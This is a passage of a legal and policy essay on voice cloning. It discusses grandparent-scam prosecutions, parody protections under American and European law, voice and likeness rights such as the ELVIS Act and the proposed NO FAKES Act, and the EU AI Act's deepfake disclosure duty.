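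The callers often asked for more money later, sometimes saying that a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash. Brightwell heard nearly the same story in Florida, which makes it more likely that gangs were sharing a script. The prosecutors describe scripts and English-speaking employees but do not mention cloned voices.

Four men, including the leader, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. A fifth man, who ran a separate call centre that shared collectors with the first, was sentenced to four years.

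The list of 13 defendants also shows whom investigators can reach. Eight collected cash in the United States or recruited people who did. The others ran or managed call centres or laundered the proceeds. None is listed as an opener or a closer, the people who lied to the victims.

Collectors are easier to catch because someone has to pick up the money, but this ring's collectors usually sent rideshare drivers to the victims' homes. The drivers did not know what was in the packages, so a victim who noted the number plate would have led the police to an innocent person.

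The phone number may be no more use, since callers can display a false one, as Steve Kramer did.

Victims can recover payments only if somebody acts very quickly. In 2024 the FBI tried to freeze transfers in 2,651 cases and stopped $469 million of $651.5 million, or 72%, according to the FTC's report on older consumers. A freeze works only while the money is still in a bank account, so the FBI cannot freeze a box of cash or a wire transfer that an accomplice has already collected in Mexico.

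Prosecution can take longer when suspects are abroad. In the Massachusetts case, a grand jury indicted the leader and three of his associates in May 2024, but the Dominican authorities did not arrest them until August 2025. In a much larger case in Vermont, prosecutors accuse call centres around Montreal of taking more than $21 million between the summer of 2021 and June 2024. The IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) lists the first large group of defendants, and an announcement in May 2026 added seven more. The main charge is fraud conspiracy, which carries a maximum of 20 years, but five alleged managers also face a money-laundering charge that raises their possible total to 40, according to Michigan Public (2025).

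By October 2025, judges had sentenced only about half a dozen people in connection with the Vermont scam (Valley News, 2025). Authorities found one of the accused, Jimmy Ylimaki of Quebec, in Nicaragua. He pleaded not guilty in Vermont in March 2026 (IRS, *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment*, 2026) but had changed his plea to guilty by October (Lapierre, *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty*, 2026).

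The $21 million also casts doubt on the official loss figures. It averages roughly $7 million a year over about three years from one network, more than the FBI recorded in distress scam losses for the whole country in 2025. The years differ, and the FBI's figure may cover only cases involving AI, but such a large drop in these scams would be surprising.

Organisers can receive long prison sentences. In May 2026 a judge in Pittsburgh sentenced Stefano Zanetti, a Canadian, to more than 15 and a half years. He had run his part of a grandparent scam from abroad, according to Global News' *Grandparent scam funded cocaine, luxury toys, private flights* (2026). In September 2021 and February 2022, three-man crews who reported to him travelled to Pittsburgh to collect money. All six men went to prison, as did two helpers extradited from Panama, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In a Kentucky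 case that also involved Canadian call centres, the last of six defendants received five years and one month, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Canadian Man is the Sixth and Final Defendant Sentenced* (2025).

### Would new offences help?

These cases support the view that the law needs no new offences. Prosecutors had adequate charges and long sentences available, but finding suspects and bringing them to court took time. A statute on voice cloning would not have shortened delays such as the wait for Ylimaki's return from Nicaragua.

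Some states have nevertheless passed laws aimed at AI. In April 2025 New Jersey made it a crime to create deceptive AI audio or video for use in another crime. In July Pennsylvania created an offence of "digital forgery", which becomes a felony if the forger is trying to defraud someone of money. Both laws would cover a scammer who clones Daniel's voice. Two members of the US House introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025, which would raise the maximum penalties for existing fraud offences when they are committed with AI.

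Supporters of such laws can argue that they let the police act before a caller has taken any money. This argument is stronger when the police arrest someone who has a clone of Daniel's voice and a list of his relatives' phone numbers but has not yet called anyone. American prosecutors would otherwise have to fit that conduct into the law on schemes, attempts or conspiracies, and New Jersey's offence is simpler. The argument is weak once the caller has phoned somebody, because neither wire fraud nor the British offence requires a loss.

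But a law can punish preparation for fraud without mentioning AI. The Fraud Act makes it a crime to possess any article for use in a fraud, with up to five years in prison, and defines "article" to include electronic programs and data. Keeping a voice clone would be a crime if its owner meant to use it to defraud the grandmother, but not if the sister kept the same file for her sketch.

Suppliers are harder to deal with because, under the same Act, someone who makes or supplies an article faces up to ten years in prison only if they know it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intend somebody to use it that way. This would cover a person who sells ready-made clones to scam gangs, but not an ordinary cloning company whose product a scammer happens to choose.

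The FTC's abandoned clause went further, because "reason to know" would have been enough for liability. The industry groups Consumer Technology Association and TechNet warned that it could oblige companies to police misuse and could discourage useful products. The Abundance Institute argued that a supplier should be liable only if it had itself passed on a false statement, and that the record contained no such incident.

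Any company that sells voice cloning to the public can guess that a few of its customers will be criminals. If that counted as having reason to know, the clause would have threatened the whole industry, including services for patients who are losing their voices. The duty would be much easier to defend if it applied only when the company had reason to suspect a particular customer. Walmart already has a similar duty under existing law. In 2025 it paid $10 million to settle FTC charges that it had let scammers use its money transfer service, and the settlement bars it from paying out a transfer that it knows, or "consciously avoids knowing", results from fraud.

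Higher penalties are the least convincing of these measures. The maximum for wire fraud is already 20 years, and Zanetti, an organiser, received less. A caller in a foreign call centre who expects never to be identified has little reason to care whether the maximum is 20 years or 30. Lawmakers can use higher penalties to condemn cloning a relative's voice as an especially cruel way to steal, but a hired actor who sobs convincingly may hurt the victim just as much. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the voice was a clone, which would be difficult in a case like Del Mastro's.

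## When does the law protect a parody?

Daniel's sister does not commit fraud with her sketch, because nobody loses money through a lie. If she cloned a politician's voice instead of Daniel's, the politician might still sue her for damaging his reputation or hurting his feelings, and a legislature might ban the imitation. In the United States, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits both such lawsuits and such bans. It most strongly protects imitations that a reasonable audience would not take as fact, but it also protects many lies that people believe.

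### Jerry Falwell's "first time"

In November 1983 the pornographic magazine Hustler printed a fake advertisement for Campari, a liqueur. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked suggestively about their "first time", which turned out to mean their first taste of the drink. In Hustler's version, the well-known minister Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom of the page read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously".

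Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing actual facts, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award without a dissent. It held that public figures cannot recover damages for distress over such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice". This means knowing that the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and does not require spite.

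Falwell had argued that an outrageous publication intended to hurt him deserved no protection. The Court replied that political cartoonists often intend to hurt, and that the First Amendment protects contributions to public debate even when they come from hatred. It also thought an outrageousness test would let jurors punish opinions they disliked.

The actual malice requirement usually protects reporters who make honest mistakes. It does much less for someone who clones a politician's voice, because she knows the politician never said the words she wrote. Her defence depends almost entirely on whether a reasonable listener would believe the politician said them.

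### Lies that people do believe

In 2007, Xavier Alvarez told a California water board meeting that he was a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor, the highest American military award. He had made it up, apparently to impress people. The Stolen Valor Act made this lie a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, though the six did not agree on the reason. Four justices held that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. In their view, governments may punish long-recognised kinds of harmful speech, such as fraud and defamation, but may not make a list of subjects on which lying is illegal. The other two applied a less demanding test and objected mainly to the Act's breadth. They pointed out that laws against lying usually have limits, such as requiring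 proof that the lie harmed an identifiable victim.

The dissenters would not have protected false factual statements that do real harm and serve no legitimate interest. All nine justices would therefore have let the government punish the scammer who impersonates Daniel.

Congress passed a narrower Stolen Valor Act in 2013. According to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez*, it applies only to people who lie about their military service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. The sister's prank and the bail call differ legally in much the same way.

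### The fake police page

Anthony Novak of Parma, Ohio, made a Facebook page that looked like the local police department's and used the same profile picture. It was online for twelve hours and had about 100 followers. One post advertised a "Pedophile Reform event", and another strongly encouraged minorities not to apply for jobs with the police. Some readers loved the page and others were unsure whether it was real. About a dozen people phoned the police, and their calls lasted twelve minutes in total.

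Officers arrested Novak under a state law against using a computer to disrupt police work, and he spent four days in jail. After a jury acquitted him, he sued the officers and the city.

In *Novak v. City of Parma* (2019), a federal appeals court let part of Novak's case go ahead. Judge Thapar explained that a parody does not lose its protection because a few people, or even a hundred, are confused by it. The test is whether a reasonable reader, not the "most gullible person on Facebook," would conclude that it states actual facts. Thapar thought good parody comes close enough to reality to cause a moment of doubt.

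The court also said that a parody does not need a label. It "need not spoil its own punchline by declaring itself a parody", Thapar wrote. He gave the example of The Onion, a satirical newspaper that does not have to announce that its headlines are false, even though people have repeatedly believed them.

Novak nevertheless lost. He had deleted comments pointing out that his page was fake, and when the police posted a warning about it, he copied the warning onto his page. He said this deepened the satire. In a second decision, also called *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022), Thapar found it difficult to say whether the First Amendment protected these acts, since it does not protect impersonating the police. Because the law was unsettled, the officers had qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless they violate a clearly established right.

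The court never decided whether the page was a protected parody. Thapar ended by doubting that the page was worth a prosecution and two appeals, according to Courthouse News. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

Novak's case suggests that satirists do not have to label their work as parody, but that they take a greater risk if they remove warnings others have added. Parody also does not excuse a scam, and Thapar noted that a scammer who scattered it through a fake government website could still be guilty of impersonating the agency.

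### California's ban

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", published one titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". In it, an imitation of the vice president's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video in a post that drew more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. On 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

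One of the bills, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing realistic fakes of candidates' words or actions if the fakes were likely to harm the candidates' reputations or electoral prospects. The ban began 120 days before an election. It also covered some fakes of election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received a prohibited fake could sue the person who sent it, even if that person had only reposted it.

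The law exempted satire only if it carried a label throughout, in text at least as large as any other text in the video. A label that size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 within weeks, in his *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). His final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), held the whole law unconstitutional and permanently barred the state from enforcing it against Kohls and two other plaintiffs, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Mendez had also ruled against the companion law aimed at online platforms, though Legal Newsline reports that he did so without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment.

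California had compared the fakes to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez found that AB 2839 went much further. A defamation claim generally requires harm that has already happened, and a civil fraud claim requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. The crime of wire fraud requires neither reliance nor harm, but the liar must be seeking money or property. Under AB 2839, a reasonable likelihood of harm to somebody's electoral prospects was enough.

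The law also prohibited fakes that damaged a candidate but allowed fakes that flattered one. Mendez therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government to prove that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, and cited the Biden robocall among the state's evidence. But California could have chosen a narrower law, such as one against lies about when, where or how to vote, or one that let only the candidates harmed by a fake sue over it. Neither would have restricted Kohls's joke about Harris unless it harmed her in a way the law recognises. A law against lies about voting procedures could still have covered the robocall.

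Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders could please some voters and repel others, so its maker could not know whether it would harm the candidate. Even the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

### Montana and New Mexico

Montana passed a milder law in 2025. It allows AI-generated political advertisements but requires disclaimers, within 60 days of an election, on those that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. Dan Bartel, a former state lawmaker, sent mailers with altered pictures of three candidates, who complained to the state's election regulator.

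Bartel and his political committee sued. Just before a hearing in August 2026, the regulator accepted that the mailers were protected satire and said the complaints should be dismissed, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, from Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The lawyers suspected that the state wanted to avoid a ruling.

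Judge Susan Watters ruled anyway, finding on 16 September that the law probably violates the First Amendment and barring Montana from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a commentary on a conservative opinion site, identifies viewpoint discrimination as the problem. Like California's law, Montana's burdened attacks on candidates more than praise. The injunction is preliminary, and other campaigns still have to comply with the law.

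A trial judge's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. So although The Babylon Bee had won in California, it had to start again when it sued New Mexico in August 2026 over the state's law on political deepfakes.

### Is there time to answer a fake?

The states' best argument is that a realistic fake can mislead people before anyone can correct it. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* warns of falsehoods that spread widely and "with unprecedented speed". California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The Montana act also compares a deepfake to forcing someone to say or do something on video, which resembles Kirkpatrick's objection that a simulation takes over a person's face and voice.

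Mendez replied that the usual remedy for false political speech is more speech. He cited evidence that Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, already works on a large scale. California had to prove that such alternatives would fail, and he found that it had not.

This reply seems too optimistic about corrections. Mendez quoted a 1927 Supreme Court opinion in favour of answering falsehoods with discussion, but the passage begins "If there be time", and the states' complaint is that there isn't enough. A voter who hears a fake on the morning of an election may vote before seeing any correction. Even in *Falwell*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that later speech cannot easily repair the damage a false statement of fact does to a reputation.

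In the study mentioned earlier, viewers still thought less of the politician after a fact-check, even when they knew the video was fake. This finding supports the states on this point, but it also weakens the case for labels.

Mendez's argument that the law covered too much was stronger. California's ban started four months before an election, when there is usually plenty of time to respond to a video. The argument about speed would much better support a ban limited to the last few days and to false information about voting.

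### Does a label kill the joke?

State senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored Montana's law, defended it to KTVQ as a mild measure: "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure" (*Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*). But American courts generally treat forcing people to say something as a restriction on speech. Mendez applied strict scrutiny to California's labeling requirement as well as its ban, and concluded that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

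This is doubtful as a general claim about comedy. Hustler's advertisement had a disclaimer and still deeply offended Falwell, and Kohls put the word "PARODY" in his own title. But both chose their own wording and kept it unobtrusive, whereas California's label would have covered the picture. Even if a discreet label would do little damage, a satirist can reasonably object to losing control of the timing.

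In 2024, Judge Mendez left one part of AB 2839 standing, a requirement that audio recordings include a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between. He considered this reasonable, but a half-hour podcast would need 16 announcements, which would annoy most listeners.

He struck this part down too in 2025, but mainly because it singled out candidates' recordings of themselves. He also refused to save the satire label by removing the rule about text size, because with the ban gone, the law would have required labels only on satire and not on fakes meant to deceive.

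These rulings don't settle whether a state could require one short spoken notice on every realistic clone of a candidate. Such a law would avoid several of the faults Mendez found, but under his reasoning it would still have to survive strict scrutiny, and the state would need evidence that voluntary labels and corrections were not enough.

### A podcast sketch and a private call

Suppose Daniel's sister clones a senator's voice for a sketch on her comedy podcast. The courts' tests give very different results for her sketch and the scammer's call to her grandmother.

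| Test | Cloned senator in a podcast sketch | Scammer's bail call |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | To amuse; even a wish to hurt the senator would not remove protection | To get money by deception |
| Material harm | Ridicule alone is not enough | Lost money, or an attempt to take it |
| Reasonable listener | Would not take it as fact if the words or setting make the joke clear | Would have no reason to suspect a joke |
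| Narrow tailoring | A broad ban on damaging fakes of politicians would probably fail | Fraud law is limited to lies told to obtain money or property |
| Required label | The state would have to justify it | It would expose the lie, which the caller has no right to keep up |

Narrow tailoring tests the law rather than the imitation, so a badly drafted law can be unenforceable even against someone who meant to mislead voters. For the same reason, Kohls's victory does not show that every video he might make is lawful. Harris could still sue him for defamation if he used her cloned voice to fake a damaging confession that reasonable people would believe.

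If the sister cloned Daniel's voice for the podcast, she would have less protection. Daniel is not a public figure, so if reasonable listeners believed the police had arrested him, he could usually win a defamation case without proving actual malice. In *Falwell*, the Supreme Court also noted that the actual malice requirement does not apply to the right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's identity. Some statutes on that right have their own parody exceptions.

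The prank call isn't a parody for its first minute, because the grandmother has no sign that it is a joke. *Alvarez* suggests that a state could not make the call a crime merely because it is a lie. But the grandmother could sue for emotional distress, as Falwell did, and she would not face the obstacle he faced, because she is a private person and the call has nothing to do with public debate. She would still have to show outrageous conduct and severe distress. A brief fright that ends in laughter probably wouldn't meet that standard, but one that made her fall on the stairs might.

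### When nobody can hear the difference

Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' experiments could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. If a reasonable listener cannot hear that the senator's voice is synthetic, every cloned voice might seem to fail the reasonable-listener test.

Courts have never required the audience to spot a flaw in the copy. Hustler reproduced the layout of the Campari advertisements and Novak used the police department's profile picture, but readers were supposed to recognise the joke from what the advertisement and the posts said. Few listeners would believe that the vice president had recorded a campaign advertisement calling herself a diversity hire, even if the voice were a perfect match.

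The test helps less when the script is plausible. If the cloned senator calmly announces that she will vote to close a local hospital, only the podcast's name and the laughter show that it is a sketch. Someone who receives a 20-second clip without either could reasonably believe it.

Mendez's final ruling found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satirical videos for real ones, partly because of the cloned voices. He protected the videos even so, relying on the principle from *Alvarez* that a government may not ban falsehoods without tying the ban to a recognised harm. That principle would not help the podcaster if the senator sued for defamation, because the podcaster would know that the announcement was false. She could lose if reasonable listeners believed it and it damaged the senator's reputation.

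Judging each person's act separately, as Flattery and Miller do, would be the fairest solution. The podcaster would then be safe if her regular audience could tell the clip was a joke, while a person who knowingly cut out the laughter and passed it off as news could be liable. The second *Novak* decision gives this approach some support, since the acts that troubled the court were deleting warnings and copying the official notice, not writing absurd posts. A drawback of this approach is that the senator may never find the person who edited the clip.

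Courts could instead expect satirists to make every line obviously absurd, which would reduce confusion but also penalise subtle satire. Thapar's example is a 1784 essay in which Benjamin Franklin jokingly proposed waking the French at sunrise with church bells and cannon to save candles. The underlying idea was sensible enough that governments later adopted daylight saving time.

### Satire under European human rights law

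Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects satire, but it allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society to protect other people's reputations and rights. The European Court of Human Rights therefore weighs the satirist's freedom against the harm to the person portrayed. Four justices in *Alvarez* rejected that kind of case-by-case balancing for deciding which speech the First Amendment protects.

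In *Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News v. Austria* (2007), the Strasbourg court considered an invented quotation, the printed equivalent of a short voice clone. After the Austrian skier Hermann Maier injured his leg in a road accident, a satirical article had his rival Stephan Eberharter rejoice and hope that Maier would break the other leg. The Austrian courts convicted the writer of defamation because a hurried reader might miss the irony. The Strasbourg court found that the conviction violated Article 10 and, like Thapar, did not judge satire by how the least attentive readers might understand it.

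*Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a painting closer to a face swap, in which the artist Otto Mühl had attached newspaper photographs of real people's heads to painted bodies in sexual positions. The people shown included the politician Walter Meischberger, and an Austrian court banned further exhibition of the painting. The Strasbourg court held by four votes to three that the ban violated Article 10. It noted that satire by nature exaggerates and distorts reality, and that this painting did not try to look real.

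A clone of a politician's voice is meant to sound real, so its maker could not rely on the same argument and would have to point to the script or the setting, as in the United States. The narrow vote suggests that personal dignity counts for more in Strasbourg, where Falwell might have had a better chance of keeping some of his damages.

Requiring a brief label would probably be easier to defend there too, because a state would have to show that the requirement was proportionate, not that it was the least restrictive option. The EU's separate duty to label deepfakes is already a compromise, since evident satire must carry a disclosure, but only in a form that does not spoil the work.

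## When does the law require consent or a label?

Someone who clones a voice can break the law without cheating anybody or damaging a reputation. Some laws let the person imitated decide who may use their voice or likeness. Others don't require that person's consent, but do require whoever publishes a realistic imitation to disclose that it is artificial. Neither kind of law requires proof that a relative believed the imitation or that its maker wanted money.

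### Bette Midler and the backing singer

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency had a licence to use the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to imitate Midler's record as closely as she could. People who knew Midler thought they were hearing her.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that Midler could sue under California law. The state's publicity statute did not cover her claim, because the voice in the commercial belonged to the backing singer. The court relied instead on judge-made law, holding that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

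The *Midler* rule applies equally to human mimics and machines, so it does not depend on Kirkpatrick's distinction between depicting people and simulating them. But it does not protect Daniel, because he is not a professional singer and his voice is known mainly to his family.

### Two actors hear a familiar voice

New York's protection began with Abigail Roberson, a teenager who was as little known as Daniel. A flour company had printed her portrait on its advertisements without asking, and in 1902 the state's highest court ruled against her. The legislature responded the next year with a law that is now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. It lets any living person sue if their name, picture or, now, voice is used for advertising or trade without their written consent.

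Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, tested how that law applies to clones. Clients on the freelance marketplace Fiverr had paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings. The actors say one client told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research, and another told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2023 they heard a chatbot on a podcast speak in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They traced the voice to Lovo, a voice-generation company, and accused it of selling clones of both their voices under invented names.

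In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright protects a particular recording, and a clone that speaks new sentences does not copy one. But he let the claims under the Civil Rights Law go ahead, holding that "voice" in the statute can include a digital replica, a highly realistic computer-made version of a real person's voice or likeness. He did not decide whether Lovo had done what the actors alleged. His reading of the statute still extends protection well beyond *Midler*, since neither actor had to be famous.

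### What the newer state laws add

Tennessee went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security). The act expressly defines "voice" to include a simulation. It makes people liable for knowingly making someone's voice or likeness available to the public without permission, even if they aren't advertising anything. It also covers suppliers of software whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations. Satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

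| Law | Who has the right | Uses it covers | Would it help Daniel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Midler* rule, California | Professional singers with distinctive, widely known voices | Selling a product | No |
| Civil Rights Law, New York | Any living person | Advertising or trade | Only against a commercial use |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | Any individual | Advertising, and making an imitation available to the public | Yes, if someone publishes the clone |
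| AB 1836, California | Heirs of people whose identity had commercial value when they died | Films, programmes and sound recordings | No |

Other state laws deal with consent that people give without understanding it. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes some contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable if the replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA campaigned for a similar law in New York, arguing that performers sometimes sign away such rights in fine print without realising it. Lehrman and Sage's case shows that performers can leave a recording session knowing little about how their voices will be used.

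### The NO FAKES Act

Under these laws, most Americans' rights vary from state to state. A bill before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every "human being, living or dead" a national right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, this is the fourth version of the bill in roughly three years.

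Fame is almost irrelevant to the right. It matters only when an invented voice resembles a real person's purely by coincidence. The voice's creator would then not be liable if that person has no public recognition or if the voice has no commercial value. A company that invented a voice that happened to sound like Daniel's would therefore not be liable to him, but someone who copied his voice from his holiday video could not use this defence.

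Daniel could license the right to his voice but could not sell it outright during his lifetime. A licence would need his own signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and it could last no more than ten years. For a minor, the limit would be five years and a court would have to approve the licence. After Daniel's death, his heirs would hold the right for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after his death, if they kept making authorised public use of his voice or likeness.

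Liability would depend on three main conditions:

- The replica is highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person.
- Someone displays, distributes or transmits it publicly without permission.
- They know that it is an unauthorised replica, or wilfully avoid knowing.

An individual would owe $5,000 for each work or the victim's losses plus the profits from the replica, whichever is greater. Labelling the replica would not be a defence. This is close to Kirkpatrick's view that admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible.

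The bill is more lenient toward general-purpose software than the FTC's abandoned clause would have been. A supplier would be liable mainly if it designed or promoted a product for making unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. The supplier of an app advertised for making unauthorised Taylor Swift clones would be liable, but a service that clones whatever voice a customer uploads generally would not be, even if some of its customers were scammers.

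### Taking a replica down, and putting it back

Someone who finds an unauthorised replica online could notify the platform. They would have to state a good-faith belief that none of the exceptions for expression applied. To keep its protection from liability, the platform would have to remove the material as soon as technically and practically feasible. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the material's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file.

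Those exceptions cover news, many documentary and biographical uses, and "fleeting or negligible" appearances. They also cover uses "consistent with the public interest" in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody. None applies to sexually explicit replicas.

A podcaster whose parody of a senator was removed could send a counter-notice. She would have to sign it in front of a notary, give her address and phone number, accept a federal court's jurisdiction and explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake. The platform would send a copy to the complainant. It could restore the sketch no sooner than 14 days after receiving the counter-notice, but it would not have to. If the complainant sued in the meantime, the sketch would stay down.

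Political satire can become outdated during a two-week wait. A sketch about a debate might return after people had stopped talking about the debate, and a sketch removed ten days before an election could not return until after it. The procedure would also be hard on anonymous satirists, who would have to identify themselves to the people they mock. A complainant could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify them, without first persuading a judge that the sketch was unlawful.

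### Would satire be the first to go?

The bill's sponsors present it as protection for ordinary people as well as stars. Senator Chris Coons wants everyone to own their voice and likeness, "no matter if you’re Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington", according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Blackburn, the other lead sponsor, also mentions scammers. The bill's supporters include record companies and film studios, as well as companies that would have to comply with it, such as YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI.

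Performers also worry that a replica can take their work. SAG-AFTRA's *Support the NO FAKES Act*, a letter for the public to sign, lists "the replacement of human performance itself" alongside scams and false endorsements. It argues that people need a way to get replicas removed quickly. That is a fair point, because a lawsuit that Daniel wins two years later does little to stop a clip that is spreading today.

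In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, Mullin (2026) sets out the objections to the act from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF expects platforms to remove material first and consider whether it was lawful later. Deciding whether a clip is satire is often difficult, and EFF warns that a platform that guesses wrong could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work.

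That figure is a ceiling for platforms that have not made a good-faith effort to follow the bill's procedures. A platform that had made such an effort would owe $25,000 per work, or the victim's actual losses plus the profits if that total were higher. The bill also reduces liability for a platform that reasonably but wrongly believed that something was not a digital replica. But EFF is right that this does not help with satire, because a platform might know that a voice is a clone and still misjudge whether the sketch is a parody.

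EFF's argument holds even at $25,000 rather than the higher figure, because a platform would still have little reason to take the risk for one user's joke. Leaving the clip up could be expensive, while removing it would protect the platform from liability under the bill, and nothing in the bill would make the platform pay for removing a lawful sketch.

The sponsors respond that the bill already excludes speech on First Amendment grounds and that the 2026 version adds the counter-notice to protect free speech. It also includes a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false complaint, and failing to consider the parody exception in good faith would count as knowing. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) argues that the redress for bad-faith takedowns is too weak. Although the penalty looks substantial, a satirist would have to sue to collect it, and a politician could reply that he had considered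 the exception and honestly thought the sketch was too cruel to qualify. The same penalty applies to counter-notices, and it might deter podcasters more than senators.

The wording of the exceptions is another difficulty. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that they miss several kinds of lawful speech. One example might be a clip of a senator's clone singing a sea shanty, which is silly but comments on nothing. The phrase "consistent with the public interest" could also lead judges to ask whether a parody is worthwhile, which would be hard to reconcile with *Falwell*. Courts would still have to apply the First Amendment, but that helps only people willing to go to court.

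EFF also objects that people could lose control of their own faces by signing broad contracts or clicking through a website's terms. The ten-year limit and the requirement to describe the intended uses reduce this risk but do not remove it, since people can still miss a specific description in a long contract.

The right seems easier to defend than the takedown system. Requiring platforms to restore a sketch promptly after a valid counter-notice would address much of EFF's objection, but it would also let some harmful replicas back online during the dispute.

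The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). As of summer 2026, the House Judiciary Committee had not acted on its version, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, which suggests that Congress could attach the bill to must-pass legislation at the end of the year. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

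If it passed, the bill would leave in place state laws on replicas in expressive works that existed on 2 January 2025, but override many later ones. SAG-AFTRA lists the ELVIS Act and AB 2602 among the protections that would remain.

### Denmark's proposal

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. The draft would require consent before anyone made a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice available to the public. Like the American bill, it would protect private people as well as celebrities. The protection would last until 50 years after death.

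The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of people in power or society. The exemption does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. An imitation of a minister announcing free beer would presumably be exempt, but a deadpan imitation of a minister telling people to stop taking a medicine might not be, even if the maker meant it as a joke, because of the harm it could cause.

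The draft set 31 March 2026 as its starting date, and an enacted version could differ from these terms.

### The European duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people who use AI to create a deepfake to disclose that the result is artificial, even if the person imitated agreed to it. Under the NO FAKES Act, a clone could be unlawful even if it is labelled.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Audio alone is enough, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Viewers and listeners must learn that a deepfake is artificial by the time they first see or hear it, so a notice in the closing credits would come too late.

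Article 50 requires companies that provide generative systems to ensure that software can detect the output as artificial. The "deployer", the person or organisation using the system, must make the visible or audible disclosure. The term "deployer" excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Daniel's sister would therefore need no label for the birthday party, but she probably would for a podcast she ran as a business.

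A lighter duty applies to evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The maker must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work", according to the rule as quoted by PPC Land. This lighter duty does not apply to advertising. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to preserving the work's normal use and quality when they disclose a deepfake, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

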